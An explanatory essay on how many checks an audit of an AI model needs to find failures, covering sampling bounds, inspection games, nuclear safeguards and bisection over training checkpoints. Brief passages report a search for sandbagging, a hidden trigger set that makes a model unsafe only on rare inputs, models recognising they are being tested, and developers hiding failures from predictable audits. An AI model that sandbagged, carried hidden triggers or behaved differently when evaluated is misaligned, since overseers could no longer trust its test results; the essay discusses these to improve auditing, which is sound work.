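# How many checks a limited audit needs to find a model's failures

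## Checks, failures and budgets

An audit of an AI model is an organised attempt to find out whether the model meets a stated requirement. An audit can also cover a whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the auditing of frontier AI (the most capable systems) as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. In the part of that work that concerns the model itself, auditors look at particular things the model has done and decide whether each was acceptable.

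A check examines a test item once and returns pass or fail. A failure is an input, output or step on which the model breaks the requirement. The budget is the maximum number of checks the auditor can run. The budget needed depends on what the auditor wants to learn and what they already know about how failures are arranged.

### What an auditor examines, and what it costs

The simplest test item is a prompt, which is a question or task that the auditor sends to the model. A judge (a person, program or model) then decides whether the item passed by comparing the answer with the requirement. A benchmark is a standard collection of such tasks with a scoring rule.

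Items get longer when the model works as an agent, meaning it runs in a loop and uses tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Each task then produces a transcript of the instruction, the agent's comments, its tool calls and the tools' output. An auditor can treat the whole transcript as one item or each step as an item. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) separates questions about single messages, whole transcripts and populations of transcripts.

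The items in an audit can also be checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined when misaligned behaviour appears as a model trains on the narrow task of writing insecure code, evaluating a checkpoint every 5 steps over 40 steps. In 5 of the 7 training runs that ended in misalignment, stopping at an earlier checkpoint avoided it completely and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Storage limits which checkpoints are available to audit. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) describes checkpoints saved at irregular intervals between updates 100 and 30,800, more frequently early in training, because keeping every version would have cost too much.

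Running checks on an agent is expensive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of a single pass over several benchmarks. Attempting the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified with Claude 5 cost $715, or $1.43 a task. Attempting the 54 tasks in Commit0, another software benchmark, cost $674 with Claude 5, or about $12.50 a task, and $64 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agent tasks cost far more than ordinary questions because every step requires at least one model call and a task can run for dozens of steps. Development teams also pay repeatedly because they evaluate again after each change to the prompt, the surrounding software or the model.

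Reading transcripts takes time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a study in which agents built on 9 models attempted 71 hacking tasks, producing 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. When CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own evaluations for cheating, it judged that reviewing every transcript by hand was infeasible and built a system of language-model reviewers to help.

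*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) treats each check as a purchase that reveals one agent's result on one task and incurs that task's cost. The study tests budgets between 1% and 25% of the cost of checking everything. Counting checks instead of dollars treats all checks as equally expensive. The Commit0 prices show how rough this approximation is, but it makes exact answers possible.

### Detect, locate, map

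An auditor may have any of three goals: detecting (showing that at least one item fails), locating (identifying a failing item), or mapping (determining whether each item passes or fails). Mapping identifies every failing item, and identifying one is enough to show that a failure exists, so detecting never needs more checks than locating, and locating never needs more than mapping.

Detecting a fault, locating one and mapping them all can take very different numbers of checks. Suppose a program has eight changes, and the auditor can check any group of them together. A check fails if any change in the group is faulty. One check of all eight detects whether there is a fault. If it fails, the auditor checks four of the changes. If that check also fails, there is a fault among those four; otherwise, there is one among the other four. Two more checks narrow the search to two changes and then to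 one, so locating a fault takes four checks in all. Mapping takes eight, because there are 256 possible patterns of good and faulty changes, and it takes eight pass-or-fail results to tell them all apart.

When each check covers a single item, the check that detects a failure also locates it. Mapping all the failures still takes longer. If only the third of eight items fails and the auditor checks them from left to right, detection takes three checks and mapping takes eight.

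Within a single long output, detecting a failure differs in practice from warning of it before it begins. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that many language-model failures begin at a specific token (a word or piece of a word), called the onset. They studied repetitive degeneration, in which a model starts to repeat itself. A rule that used only the length of the response sorted failed responses from sound ones almost perfectly. Monitors that did equally well at this sorting differed greatly in how well they warned of the onset.

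Which tasks an auditor should check also depends on whether the goal is to estimate a failure rate or to find failing examples. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing 100 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks to test one agent, GPT 5.2 Codex. Spreading the 100 tasks across categories estimated the agent's success rate to within 0.8 percentage points and cut the cost from $225 to $47. Choosing the tasks that a language model had judged hardest was better for finding failures. Of those tasks, 53.0% exposed a failure, compared with 27.4% of tasks chosen at random.

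### Worst case and average, fixed plans and adaptive ones

The worst-case count of a plan is the number of checks it needs under the least favourable arrangement of failures. Its average count is the mean over all arrangements, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose that exactly one of eight items fails, that the auditor knows this, and that each check covers one item. If the auditor checks the items in order, the worst-case count is seven, because if the first seven pass, the eighth must be the failure. If every position is equally likely, the average count is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7)/8, or about 4.4. Unlike the worst-case count, this average depends on the assumption that all positions are equally likely, which an auditor often has no grounds to make.

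Plans also differ in when the auditor chooses the items. In a fixed plan, such as evaluating a checkpoint every five steps, the auditor chooses every item before the first result comes in, so all the checks can run at once. In an adaptive plan, the auditor can use earlier results to choose later items, but must wait for those results.

Many audits combine the two. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the system card (the safety report released with a model) on Anthropic's search for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Anthropic drew 1,000 evaluation transcripts at random from several versions of the model and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade them all. A researcher then reviewed the grader's responses wherever its scores were suspicious, so the second round depended on the first. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6.

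Choosing each check based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number of checks needed when failures follow an order. Suppose eight items are ranked from easiest to hardest and failures are monotone, meaning that if an item fails, every harder item fails too. There are nine possible arrangements, from no failures to eight. A fixed plan must check all eight items to distinguish them, because each neighbouring pair of arrangements differs on only one item. For example, only item 5 distinguishes failures that start at item 5 from failures that start at item 6. An adaptive plan that starts near the middle and keeps halving the remaining range needs at most four checks.

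### The adversary argument

Describing a plan is enough to show that it works. Showing that no plan can do better is harder, because the proof has to cover plans nobody has thought of. Most such proofs use one of two arguments.

*Adversary Arguments* (Erickson, 2009) introduces an adversary argument through a card game with a cheating dealer. In an audit, the dealer's role goes to an imagined opponent who has not decided in advance which items fail. Whenever the auditor checks an item, the opponent picks the answer that prolongs the search, but at least one complete list of passes and failures must always agree with every answer so far.

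An auditor who checks eight items with no known structure, one at a time, needs all eight checks to guarantee a correct report on whether any item fails. Suppose the opponent answers "pass" every time. After seven checks, two lists still fit the answers: one in which all eight items pass, and one in which the unchecked item fails. The opponent can then produce whichever list contradicts the auditor's report. By the same reasoning, a list of N items requires all N checks.

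The proof does not depend on the order of the checks, so it covers every fixed plan and every adaptive one. It also covers locating and mapping failures, because doing either would settle whether a failure exists. The proof's use of an opponent does not imply that models scheme against their auditors. The opponent always ends with an ordinary list that would have given the same answers, and the auditor could have been checking that list from the start. The argument rules out certainty with fewer checks, but random sampling can use fewer by accepting a chance of missing the failure.

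The opponent is weaker if both sides know that exactly one of the eight items fails. It can still answer "pass" to the first six checks, but that leaves only two candidates, and the seventh check shows which one fails.

### The information bound

The other argument is based on counting possibilities. *Lower Bounds*, a lecture from the same course, draws a plan as a decision tree. Each branching point is a check, each branch is one of its answers, and each end point is a conclusion. The worst-case number of checks is the number on the longest path from the top to an end point. If every check has a pass-or-fail answer and the longest path has k checks, the tree has at most 2^k end points, so telling M possibilities apart takes at least log2 M checks, rounded up, in the worst case.

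If exactly one of eight items fails, M is 8 and the bound is 3. If it is also possible that none fails, M is 9 and the bound is 4. If the eight items can fail in any combination, a map of them has 256 possible results and the bound is 8, which is why group tests did not help with mapping the program changes.

*Lower Bounds and Computational Complexity*, another set of lecture notes, reaches the same figure by imagining an opponent who chooses the answer to each check. Each check splits the remaining candidates into those that would give "pass" and those that would give "fail", and the opponent picks the answer that keeps the larger group, so no answer rules out more than half of them. With eight candidates, at least four remain after the first answer and at least two after the second, so it takes at least three answers to get down to one.

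The information bound is a minimum, and the notes stress that there may be no plan that reaches it. On an unstructured list, it can be far below the number of checks needed. Detecting a failure has only two possible verdicts, so the bound is one check, but the adversary argument showed that eight items need eight checks. Locating the one failure among eight items has a bound of three checks but takes seven checks of single items, because each pass rules out only one candidate.

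Whether an auditor can reach the floor depends on what each check can test. *Lower Bounds* gives the example of finding the largest of n numbers. If any yes-or-no question is allowed, such as whether the largest number sits in an odd position, about log2 n questions are enough. If only comparisons between two of the numbers are allowed, the task takes n − 1. Order can also reduce the number of checks an auditor needs. OpenDSA, an online computer science textbook, explains that a sorted list gives a search information that an unsorted one lacks. With monotone failures, one result in the middle of the ranking settles about half of the list.

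### An audit of 1,024 items

A larger example is a set of 1,024 test items, such as agent tasks that each have a clear rule for passing. Because 1,024 is 2^10, the set can be halved evenly until one item is left. The table gives the worst-case counts for this set beside those for eight items.

| What the auditor knows and can do | Goal | 8 items | 1,024 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known structure, one item per check | Detect, locate or map | 8 | 1,024 |
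| Exactly one item fails, one item per check | Locate | 7 | 1,023 |
| Known ranking with monotone failures, one item per check | Map | 4 | 11 |
| No known structure, any group of items per check | Locate | 4 | 11 |
| No known structure, any group of items per check | Map | 8 | 1,024 |

Mapping the ranked list takes 11 checks because failures can start at any of the 1,024 items or not occur at all, which makes 1,025 possibilities, one more than 10 checks can distinguish. Detecting whether there are any failures on that list takes one check, of the hardest item. Mapping a ranked list of 1,024 items takes only seven more checks than mapping one of eight items, although the list is 128 times as long. At the $1.43 a task that Claude 5 cost on SWE-bench Verified, 11 checks would cost about $16 and 1,024 checks about $1,460. If a person needed half an hour to read each transcript, 11 checks would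 take 5.5 hours and 1,024 would take 512 hours.

These counts belong to a textbook setting, and each of its assumptions can fail in practice:

- The list is fixed. The items, and the model's result on each, stay the same during the audit and afterwards. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI systems change constantly and that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.
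- The order is known, wherever a count relies on one. Dubois and colleagues advise reviewers to look for models that solved much harder tasks while failing easier ones, a pattern that monotone failures would exclude.
- Each answer is correct. In the AI Security Institute's study, one agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. A failed task can reflect such a refusal, or a bug in the test, when the auditor meant to measure ability.
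- Each answer is repeatable. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench, whose agents attempt each of 89 tasks five times. The result for a task is a fraction, which a single pass or fail cannot express.
- The model does not react to the audit. Dubois and colleagues cite AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, in which error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark" and so revealed the evaluation to the model. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

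## Finding failures when nothing is known about where they lie

An auditor who knows nothing about where failures lie must check all 1,024 items to be certain that none fails. With random sampling, the auditor can run fewer checks by accepting a stated chance of missing every failure. How many fewer depends mostly on how many items fail. If ten of the 1,024 fail, 264 random checks will find at least one with 95% probability. If only one fails, reaching the same probability takes 973 checks.

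### The chance of a hit

Suppose that r of N items fail and that the auditor draws m different items at random, with every set of m items equally likely. Write C(N, m) for the number of ways to choose m items from N. The draw misses every failure only if all m items come from the N − r that pass, and there are C(N − r, m) such draws. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − C(N − r, m)/C(N, m).

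Suppose two of eight items are failures and an audit checks three items. There are 56 ways to choose three items from eight, and 20 of them avoid both failures, so the chance of finding at least one failure is 36/56, or about 64%.

Often there is no list to draw from. An auditor may sample prompts from a practically endless stream of user requests, where each draw fails with the same probability ε, the failure rate, whatever the other draws did. All m draws pass with probability (1 − ε)^m, so the chance of at least one hit is

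1 − (1 − ε)^m.

This formula also covers a finite list if the auditor puts each item back after checking it. Putting items back wastes some checks on repeats, so for a list the first formula always gives better odds of finding a failure. Food inspectors use the second formula. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), uses it to give the number of samples needed to find at least one violation, with a chosen probability, at a given violation rate.

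### How many checks that takes

To keep the chance of missing every failure at or below η, the auditor needs (1 − ε)^m ≤ η. Taking logarithms gives m ≥ ln(1/η)/(−ln(1 − ε)). When ε is small, −ln(1 − ε) is only slightly larger than ε, so about ln(1/η)/ε checks are enough.

For 95% assurance, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is 2.996, so the number of checks needed is about three divided by the failure rate. Rivest (2006) calls this the Rule of Three in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, which deals mainly with election audits. For a 1% failure rate, the rule gives 300 checks and the exact formula gives 299. For a 0.1% rate, the exact formula gives 2,995. At $1.43 a task, as on SWE-bench Verified, those two audits would cost about $430 and $4,280.

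The number of checks needed depends more on how rare a failure is than on how sure the auditor wants to be of finding it. A failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many checks to detect. Cutting the chance of a miss from 5% to 0.5% adds only about 230 checks at a 1% failure rate.

For a fixed list, a computer can try successive values of m in the first formula. Aslam, Popa and Rivest (2007) give a version that needs only a calculator. With c as the wanted assurance, the number of checks is

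(N − (r − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/r)), rounded up.

For 1,024 items with ten failures and 95% assurance, this gives 264 checks, which is also the exact answer. The independent-draw formula gives 306. The table shows the exact number of checks for the same list with different numbers of failures. Its last column is the average position of the first failure when the auditor checks the items in random order.

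| Failing items among 1,024 | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% | Average position of first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 973 | 1,014 | 512.5 |
| 2 | 795 | 922 | 341.7 |
| 5 | 461 | 616 | 170.8 |
| 10 | 264 | 377 | 93.2 |
| 50 | 59 | 88 | 20.1 |
| 100 | 29 | 44 | 10.1 |

The number of checks needed depends much less on the size of the list than on the failure rate. For 95% assurance, a list of 1,024 items with ten failures needs 264 checks, while a list of 102,400 items with 1,000 failures needs 305. Rules that fix a percentage, such as "check 1% of everything", therefore have no statistical basis in general. Rivest points out that, by the Rule of Three, a 1% sample is large enough only if at least 300 items are bad. On the 1,024-item list, a 1% sample is ten items, which finds at least one failure only about 9% of the time.

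The auditor still has to decide which r to plan for. In an election, the margin of victory determines r. Rivest takes a county with 400 precincts and a 1% margin, and assumes that nobody would dare to alter more than 20% of the votes in any one precinct. Moving a vote from one candidate to the other changes the gap by two, so each altered precinct shifts the gap by at most 40% of its votes. Reversing the result therefore takes at least ten precincts, and checking 103 of the 400 finds at least one of those ten with 95% probability. An AI audit seldom has an equivalent of the margin of victory. If one failure in the whole list would be unacceptable, r is 1, and random sampling takes almost as many checks as checking the whole list.

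### Where the first failure turns up

An auditor who stops at the first failure usually stops well before the planned number of checks. When items are checked in random order, the r failures divide the N − r passing items into r + 1 stretches, one before each failure and one after the last. Because the order is random, every stretch has the same average length, (N − r)/(r + 1). The first failure comes right after the first stretch, so its average position is (N − r)/(r + 1) + 1, which simplifies to (N + 1)/(r + 1).

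With ten failures among 1,024 items, the first failure appears at position 93 on average. A budget of 93 checks would be too small, because a sample of that size has about a 38% chance of containing no failure. The chance is this high because the average combines many early finds with a few very late ones. A sound model also takes more checks to audit than a faulty one, since no failure ends the search and the auditor runs all 264 checks.

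By the same reasoning about stretches, the last of the ten failures is at position 932 on average. An auditor who knows that there are exactly ten can stop there, but one who doesn't must check the whole list to be sure of finding every failure.

### Why earlier answers do not help

Adaptive search doesn't reduce the number of checks needed to find a first failure here, although it needed only 11 checks for the ranked list of 1,024 items. Until a failure turns up, every answer is "pass", so any rule for picking the next item from earlier answers produces one fixed sequence, which the auditor could have written down before starting. The adaptive plan finds a failure within m checks exactly when the first m items in that sequence include one.

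If r failures occupy random positions among N items, every list of m different items has the same chance of containing at least one failure, 1 − C(N − r, m)/C(N, m), so no rule for choosing the items does better than another. With 10 failures among 1,024 items, 100 passes raise the chance that any given remaining item fails from 10 in 1,024 to 10 in 924. This increase is the same for every remaining item, so it gives the auditor no reason to prefer one to another.

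*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint (Srivastava, February 2026), extends this argument to models with too many possible inputs to list. The evaluator is adaptive and sees only the model's outputs. The model is safe except on a hidden set of inputs, called the trigger set.

The construction hides the trigger set with a random function h, which assigns every input a number between 0 and 1. An input belongs to the set if its number is below ε. Srivastava draws h from an m-wise independent family, which means that the numbers assigned to any m different inputs are independent. Random polynomials with m coefficients form such a family when computed in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number. When m = 2, for example, the polynomial is a random straight line, and knowing its height at one point gives no information about its height at any other point.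 With m coefficients, even knowing the values at m − 1 points gives no information about the value at another.

Lemma 3.3 follows because each new query lands in the trigger set with probability exactly ε, whatever the evaluator has learned so far. The expected number of hits in m queries is therefore mε, and the chance of at least one hit can't exceed that number. With ε at 0.1%, 100 queries have at most a 10% chance of hitting the trigger set, however the evaluator chooses them.

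The bound loosens as m grows, and at 1,000 queries it reaches 100%, so it no longer limits the chance of success. The written-list argument gives the exact chance for the same construction. As long as every answer is a pass, the evaluator's rule selects a fixed sequence of m inputs whose numbers are independent. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − ε)^m, or 63% at 1,000 queries.

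Theorem 6.1 covers independent random queries that each hit the trigger set with probability ε. The first hit takes 1/ε queries on average, and ln(1/η)/ε queries detect the trigger set with probability at least 1 − η. Although the theorem uses the word "requires" for this second number, its proof shows only that this many queries are enough. The difference is tiny in the preprint's example of a 0.1% rate and 95% detection probability, where the formula gives 2,996 queries and the exact minimum is 2,995.

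Theorem 5.1 gives a lower bound on the error in estimated risk that results from missing the trigger set. Let L be the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs in the trigger set and all others. A coin toss decides whether the evaluator faces a safe model or one with a hidden trigger set. Unless a query hits the set, both models give the same answers, and the evaluator can only guess which one it faces. Srivastava concludes that for any evaluator with m queries, there is some model on which the expected error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε).

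With ε at 0.1%, L at 1 and 100 queries, this error is 0.000225. It is small because the hidden set is, on average, as rare in use as in testing. Covering failures that become common in use requires further assumptions. The theorem mainly shows that an evaluator with far fewer than 1/ε queries cannot reliably tell a failure rate of ε from a rate of zero.

These results assume that failures are arranged in a way that makes them very hard to find. The trigger set has no pattern, so two prompts that differ by one word are no more likely to fail together than two unrelated ones. Outside the set, the model's outputs match a safe model's exactly, so there are no near misses to follow up. Srivastava says the bounds concern worst-case classes of models and do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. At least some failures are easier to find. In the software-repair results of Asgari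 and colleagues, using a language model's guess about which tasks were hardest nearly doubled the share of failures in the sample. No guess could do that if a random function had placed the failures. The lemma limits what an auditor can promise without assumptions, but an auditor with a good guess about where to look may do much better.

### When someone hides the failures

The analysis so far assumes that failures are distributed at random, but a developer who wants a clean report has no reason to keep them that way. If the auditor always checks the same 264 items, the developer can make sure that the model passes those and leave ten failures among the other 760, so the audit is certain to find none.

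If the auditor draws the 264 items at random, the developer cannot lower the chance of detection by choosing where the failures lie. The formula requires only that either the failures' locations or the items checked be random. Once the ten failures are in place, a random draw has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, wherever they are.

No plan, however elaborate, can guarantee a better chance of finding a failure than a plain random draw of the same size. This follows from Yao's principle, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed in 1977. Under this principle, the best result a randomised plan can guarantee against the worst arrangement of failures equals the best result a plan without randomness can achieve against the hardest random arrangement. If the developer scatters ten failures uniformly at random, every plan of 264 checks, adaptive or not, has the same 95% chance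 of finding at least one. So no plan can guarantee more than 95%, and the plain random draw already guarantees that.

The protection fails if the developer can predict the draw, or can repair the chosen items after seeing it. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives an example from Munich's public transport. Ticket inspectors there brought in only about half of what they cost, although the frequency of checks was roughly right in theory. Avenhaus suggests this was likely in part because the checks were not purely random, as habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could reach them.

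The theory behind that example goes back to arms control. In 1962 Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* modelled an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line under a treaty limiting military production. Such models became known as inspection games. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) define these as situations where an inspectorate with limited resources verifies that an operator keeps to agreed rules, and the operator may gain by breaking them. They distinguish this from quality control, where faults are accidental and nobody tries to hide them.

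An inspection game also changes the auditor's goal, because the threat of detection can deter the violation. Suppose the inspected party gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one. If β is the probability that a violation goes undetected, the expected gain from violating is dβ − b(1 − β). Avenhaus shows that complying is the better choice when β is below 1/(1 + d/b), if the inspector raises no false alarms.

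When the gain and the penalty are equal, β has to be below one half. For a violation that needs ten of the 1,024 items, 69 random checks are enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the penalty, β has to be below 10%, which takes 210 checks. Both numbers are smaller than the 264 needed for 95% detection, but they depend on knowing what the other party stands to gain and lose. They also apply only to a party that weighs penalties, so they don't cover failures that nobody put there on purpose.

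### Safeguards and discovery sampling

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces the hidden-failure problem whenever it inspects a nuclear site. A state declares how much nuclear material each item in its stock contains, and inspectors check whether any material is missing. They cannot measure every item with the most sensitive instruments, so they sample.

Their planning starts from the significant quantity, the amount of diverted material that the inspections must be able to catch. Dividing it by the content of one item gives r, the smallest number of items that a diverter would have to empty. If inspectors check n of N items, any one emptied item escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all r escape with probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to the tolerated chance of a miss, η, gives the rule

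n = N × (1 − η^(1/r)).

For 1,024 containers, ten emptied ones and 95% assurance, the rule gives a sample of 266, two more than necessary. It errs on the safe side because it treats the emptied containers' chances of missing the sample as independent, when each one that misses it leaves slightly fewer places outside the sample for the others. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* compared the rule with the exact calculation and found that the exact sample size was the same or at most three items smaller in every case relevant to safeguards.

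The assumption that the diverter empties as few items as possible is deliberately pessimistic, since a sample is less likely to include an emptied item when there are fewer of them. A diverter could instead take a little from many items. Inspectors would then be more likely to draw an affected item but less likely to notice the loss, so they combine large samples measured crudely with smaller samples measured precisely. The rule also assumes that all items hold the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines how variation in these amounts makes both the number of items a diverter must empty and the sample size needed to detect the diversion uncertain.

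The mathematics does not determine what detection probability an audit should aim for. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that an advisory group proposed numerical detection goals to the IAEA in 1977 and described them as provisional guidelines for planning.

Financial auditors call this method discovery sampling. They use it when they expect errors to be very rare and want to know whether the error rate is below a tolerable limit. In an example from the online guide chapter *Planning*, an auditor has 1,000 items, tolerates an error rate of at most 3%, and wants 95% assurance. If 30 items are wrong, a sample of 94 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A sample with no errors therefore lets the auditor put an upper limit on the error rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

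*Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, applies the method to physical surfaces. It divides the surface into equal cells and calculates the chance that a random sample of them includes at least one unacceptable cell.

Some auditors use discovery sampling only as a first stage. Haney describes audits of health-care claims that begin with a probe sample of, for example, 30 claims. If the share of overpayments exceeds a threshold such as 5%, the auditor draws a full sample; otherwise the audit may end there. Stopping early saves checks but can miss errors. By the formula, when 5% of claims are wrong, a random sample of 30 contains no errors about 21% of the time.

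Auditing rules do not always require these calculations. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US body that oversees auditors of public companies, allows both statistical and non-statistical sampling and requires professional judgement in either case. An auditor who selects items by judgement may find more errors than one who selects them at random. But the detection probabilities above hold only for random selection, and an audited party that can predict which items the auditor will choose can hide failures in the others.

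## Searching a single ordered list, and what happens when the order fails

Random sampling needs 973 checks for a 95% chance of catching a single failing item among 1,024. If the items are ordered and failures are monotone, meaning that every item after the first failure also fails, 10 or 11 checks are enough to find where the failures begin. For example, suppose a developer saved 1,024 versions of a model during training, numbered in order, and at some point the model acquired a fault that every later version shares. The auditor wants to find the first faulty version, and each check runs one version through a fixed test.

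### Bisection

Bisection means checking the middle of the range that could still contain the answer, then repeating on the half that remains. Suppose the auditor already knows, perhaps from user complaints, that version 1,024 fails. The auditor tracks the latest version known to pass and the earliest version known to fail, which start at 0 (since nothing has passed yet) and 1,024. Each check tests the version halfway between them, which replaces the first number if it passes and the second if it fails. When the two numbers differ by one, the higher one is the first failing version.

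If the fault appeared at version 700, the search runs like this:

| Check | Version | Result | Where the first failure can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | pass | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | fail | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | pass | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | fail | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | pass | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | pass | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | pass | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | fail | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | pass | 699–700 |
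| 10 | 699 | pass | 700 |

Each check halves the number of candidates, so ten checks narrow 1,024 candidates to one. If there may be no faulty version, the auditor checks version 1,024 first. If it passes, no version is faulty and the search ends after one check. If it fails, the auditor runs the ten checks above, for a total of 11.

No plan can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten checks. By the information bound, nine checks can distinguish at most 2^9 = 512 possibilities, and there are 1,024. Ten checks are enough if a faulty version certainly exists. If there may be no faulty version, that adds a 1,025th possibility and requires an eleventh check.

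Bisection can narrow the change down only to the gap between two neighbouring saved versions. When a developer saves versions at irregular intervals, as in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, some of these gaps cover many training updates.

### When failing checks are expensive

A failing check can do more harm than a passing one. An agent that fails a test of careful file handling may destroy the files, and a provider might suspend an auditor whose prompts keep setting off its policy-violation detector. Bisection does not account for this difference, and if version 1 is already faulty, all ten checks fail.

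Suppose the auditor can afford at most k failing checks. Among the possible sequences of m results, C(m, i) contain exactly i fails, so m checks can separate at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)

cases. For k = 2 the sum is 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2. With 44 checks it comes to 991, and with 45 it comes to 1,036, so 1,024 versions need 45 checks.

A plan that achieves this starts at version 45. If that version fails, the auditor has one failing check left and must check versions 1, 2, 3 and so on, which takes at most 44 more checks. If version 45 passes, the auditor jumps ahead 44 versions to 89, then 43 to 132, and so on. Each jump is one version shorter than the last because each check already made leaves one fewer for the final scan. If the fault starts at version 700, the twentieth check lands on version 710 and fails. The auditor then goes back to 685 and checks each version up to 700, which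 takes 16 more checks, for a total of 36, of which two fail.

| Failing checks allowed | Checks needed for 1,024 versions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 5 to 9 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 |

Most of the saving in checks comes from allowing a second failing check. The saving from each additional failing check then shrinks quickly, and an auditor allowed five failing checks needs only one more check in total than an auditor with no limit.

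In *Auditing*, Sabato, Sarwate and Srebro (2013) study an extreme version of the problem in which one outcome is free and the other costs money. Their example is credit-card fraud, where investigating a fraudulent transaction is worthwhile but investigating an honest one wastes effort and perhaps goodwill, so they count only the investigations of honest transactions. On an ordered list of m items with a single threshold between the two outcomes, any method needs at least about log2 m checks in total, and bisection may pay for about that many. A scan from the free end pays for only one. If failing checks cost money, the auditor starts at version 1 and moves up until a check fails, as in the first row of the table; if passing checks cost money, the auditor starts at version 1,024 and moves down.

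The method also works on lists that break the order in a few places. Suppose only failing checks cost money, and the best possible threshold puts at most k items on the wrong side. The auditor scans from the passing end until k + 1 checks have failed, then picks the threshold that misplaces the fewest checked items. That threshold is also the best for the whole list. Any threshold further along would count all k + 1 failures as passes, which is more errors than the best threshold makes. The remaining thresholds all treat the unchecked items the same way, so checking those items could not change the choice.

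The auditor must know a limit on k in advance. For items drawn from a population, Sabato and colleagues prove that if the auditor doesn't have at least a rough idea of the error rate, the number of paid outcomes must grow with the logarithm of one over that rate. The number of checks in ordinary search grows the same way.

The gap is larger when items have several numerical features and the expensive outcomes all lie inside a box. With d features, an auditor who scans along each one pays for at most 2d expensive outcomes, while an auditor who pays for every check may have to check all m items. If the expensive outcomes lie outside the box, the auditor must pay m times for some sets of m items.

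### Running checks at the same time

In bisection, the auditor must wait for each result before choosing the next version, so ten one-day checks take ten days. An auditor with enough computers can run b checks at once, spaced evenly across the range, which cuts the range into b + 1 parts. If failures are monotone, each round gives a run of passes followed by a run of fails. The switch can come in only b + 1 places, so no choice of b versions can guarantee shrinking the range by more than a factor of b + 1.

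An auditor who runs three checks at a time needs five rounds to search 1,024 versions, because 4^5 = 1,024. With 31 checks at a time, the auditor needs two rounds, because 32^2 = 1,024. In the first round, the auditor checks versions 32, 64, 96 and so on up to 992. If version 672 passes and version 704 fails, the auditor checks the 31 versions between them in the second round.

The shorter search requires two rounds of 31 checks, or 62 in total, compared with ten for bisection. If each check were a full pass over SWE-bench Verified at the $715 it cost with Claude 5, the ten-day search would cost $7,150 and the two-day search $44,330. Running three checks at a time is a compromise that would take 15 checks over five days and cost $10,725.

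### When failures are not monotone

Further training can remove a fault and later bring it back. Suppose versions 200 to 260 fail, versions 261 to 699 pass, and every version from 700 on fails. An auditor who bisects this list gets exactly the results in the first table, because none of the ten versions checked lies between 200 and 260. The search returns 700, and the auditor cannot tell from the results that versions 200 to 260 also fail.

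Even when the order fails, bisection will find a real change from pass to fail once it has a passing version and a later failing one. Each further check keeps a pass at the lower end and a fail at the upper end, and the gap narrows until the two versions are adjacent. The auditor can therefore correctly report that version 699 passes and version 700 fails. But the claim that 700 is the first failing version depends on monotonicity, which the ten checks did not test. A developer who assumes that every version before 700 is safe might go back to version 250 without knowing whether it passes.

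Spot checks can test bisection's assumption that versions 1 to 699 all pass. In this example 61 of them fail, and by the detection formula, 33 random checks among the 699 have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If a spot check finds the failure at version 230, the auditor can bisect the versions below it and reach version 200 in at most eight more checks. Bisection and spot checks together then take about 50 checks, far fewer than 1,024.

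If the auditor has reason to think that faults last for a while once they appear, evenly spaced checking needs fewer checks than random checking. Checking every 61st version, from 61 to 671, takes 11 checks and cannot miss a block of 61 consecutive failures among the first 699 versions. It can easily miss 61 failures scattered one at a time, whereas the random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 61 however they are arranged. Neither method is good at finding a single failure. Random checking needs 665 checks for a 95% chance of finding one faulty version among 699.

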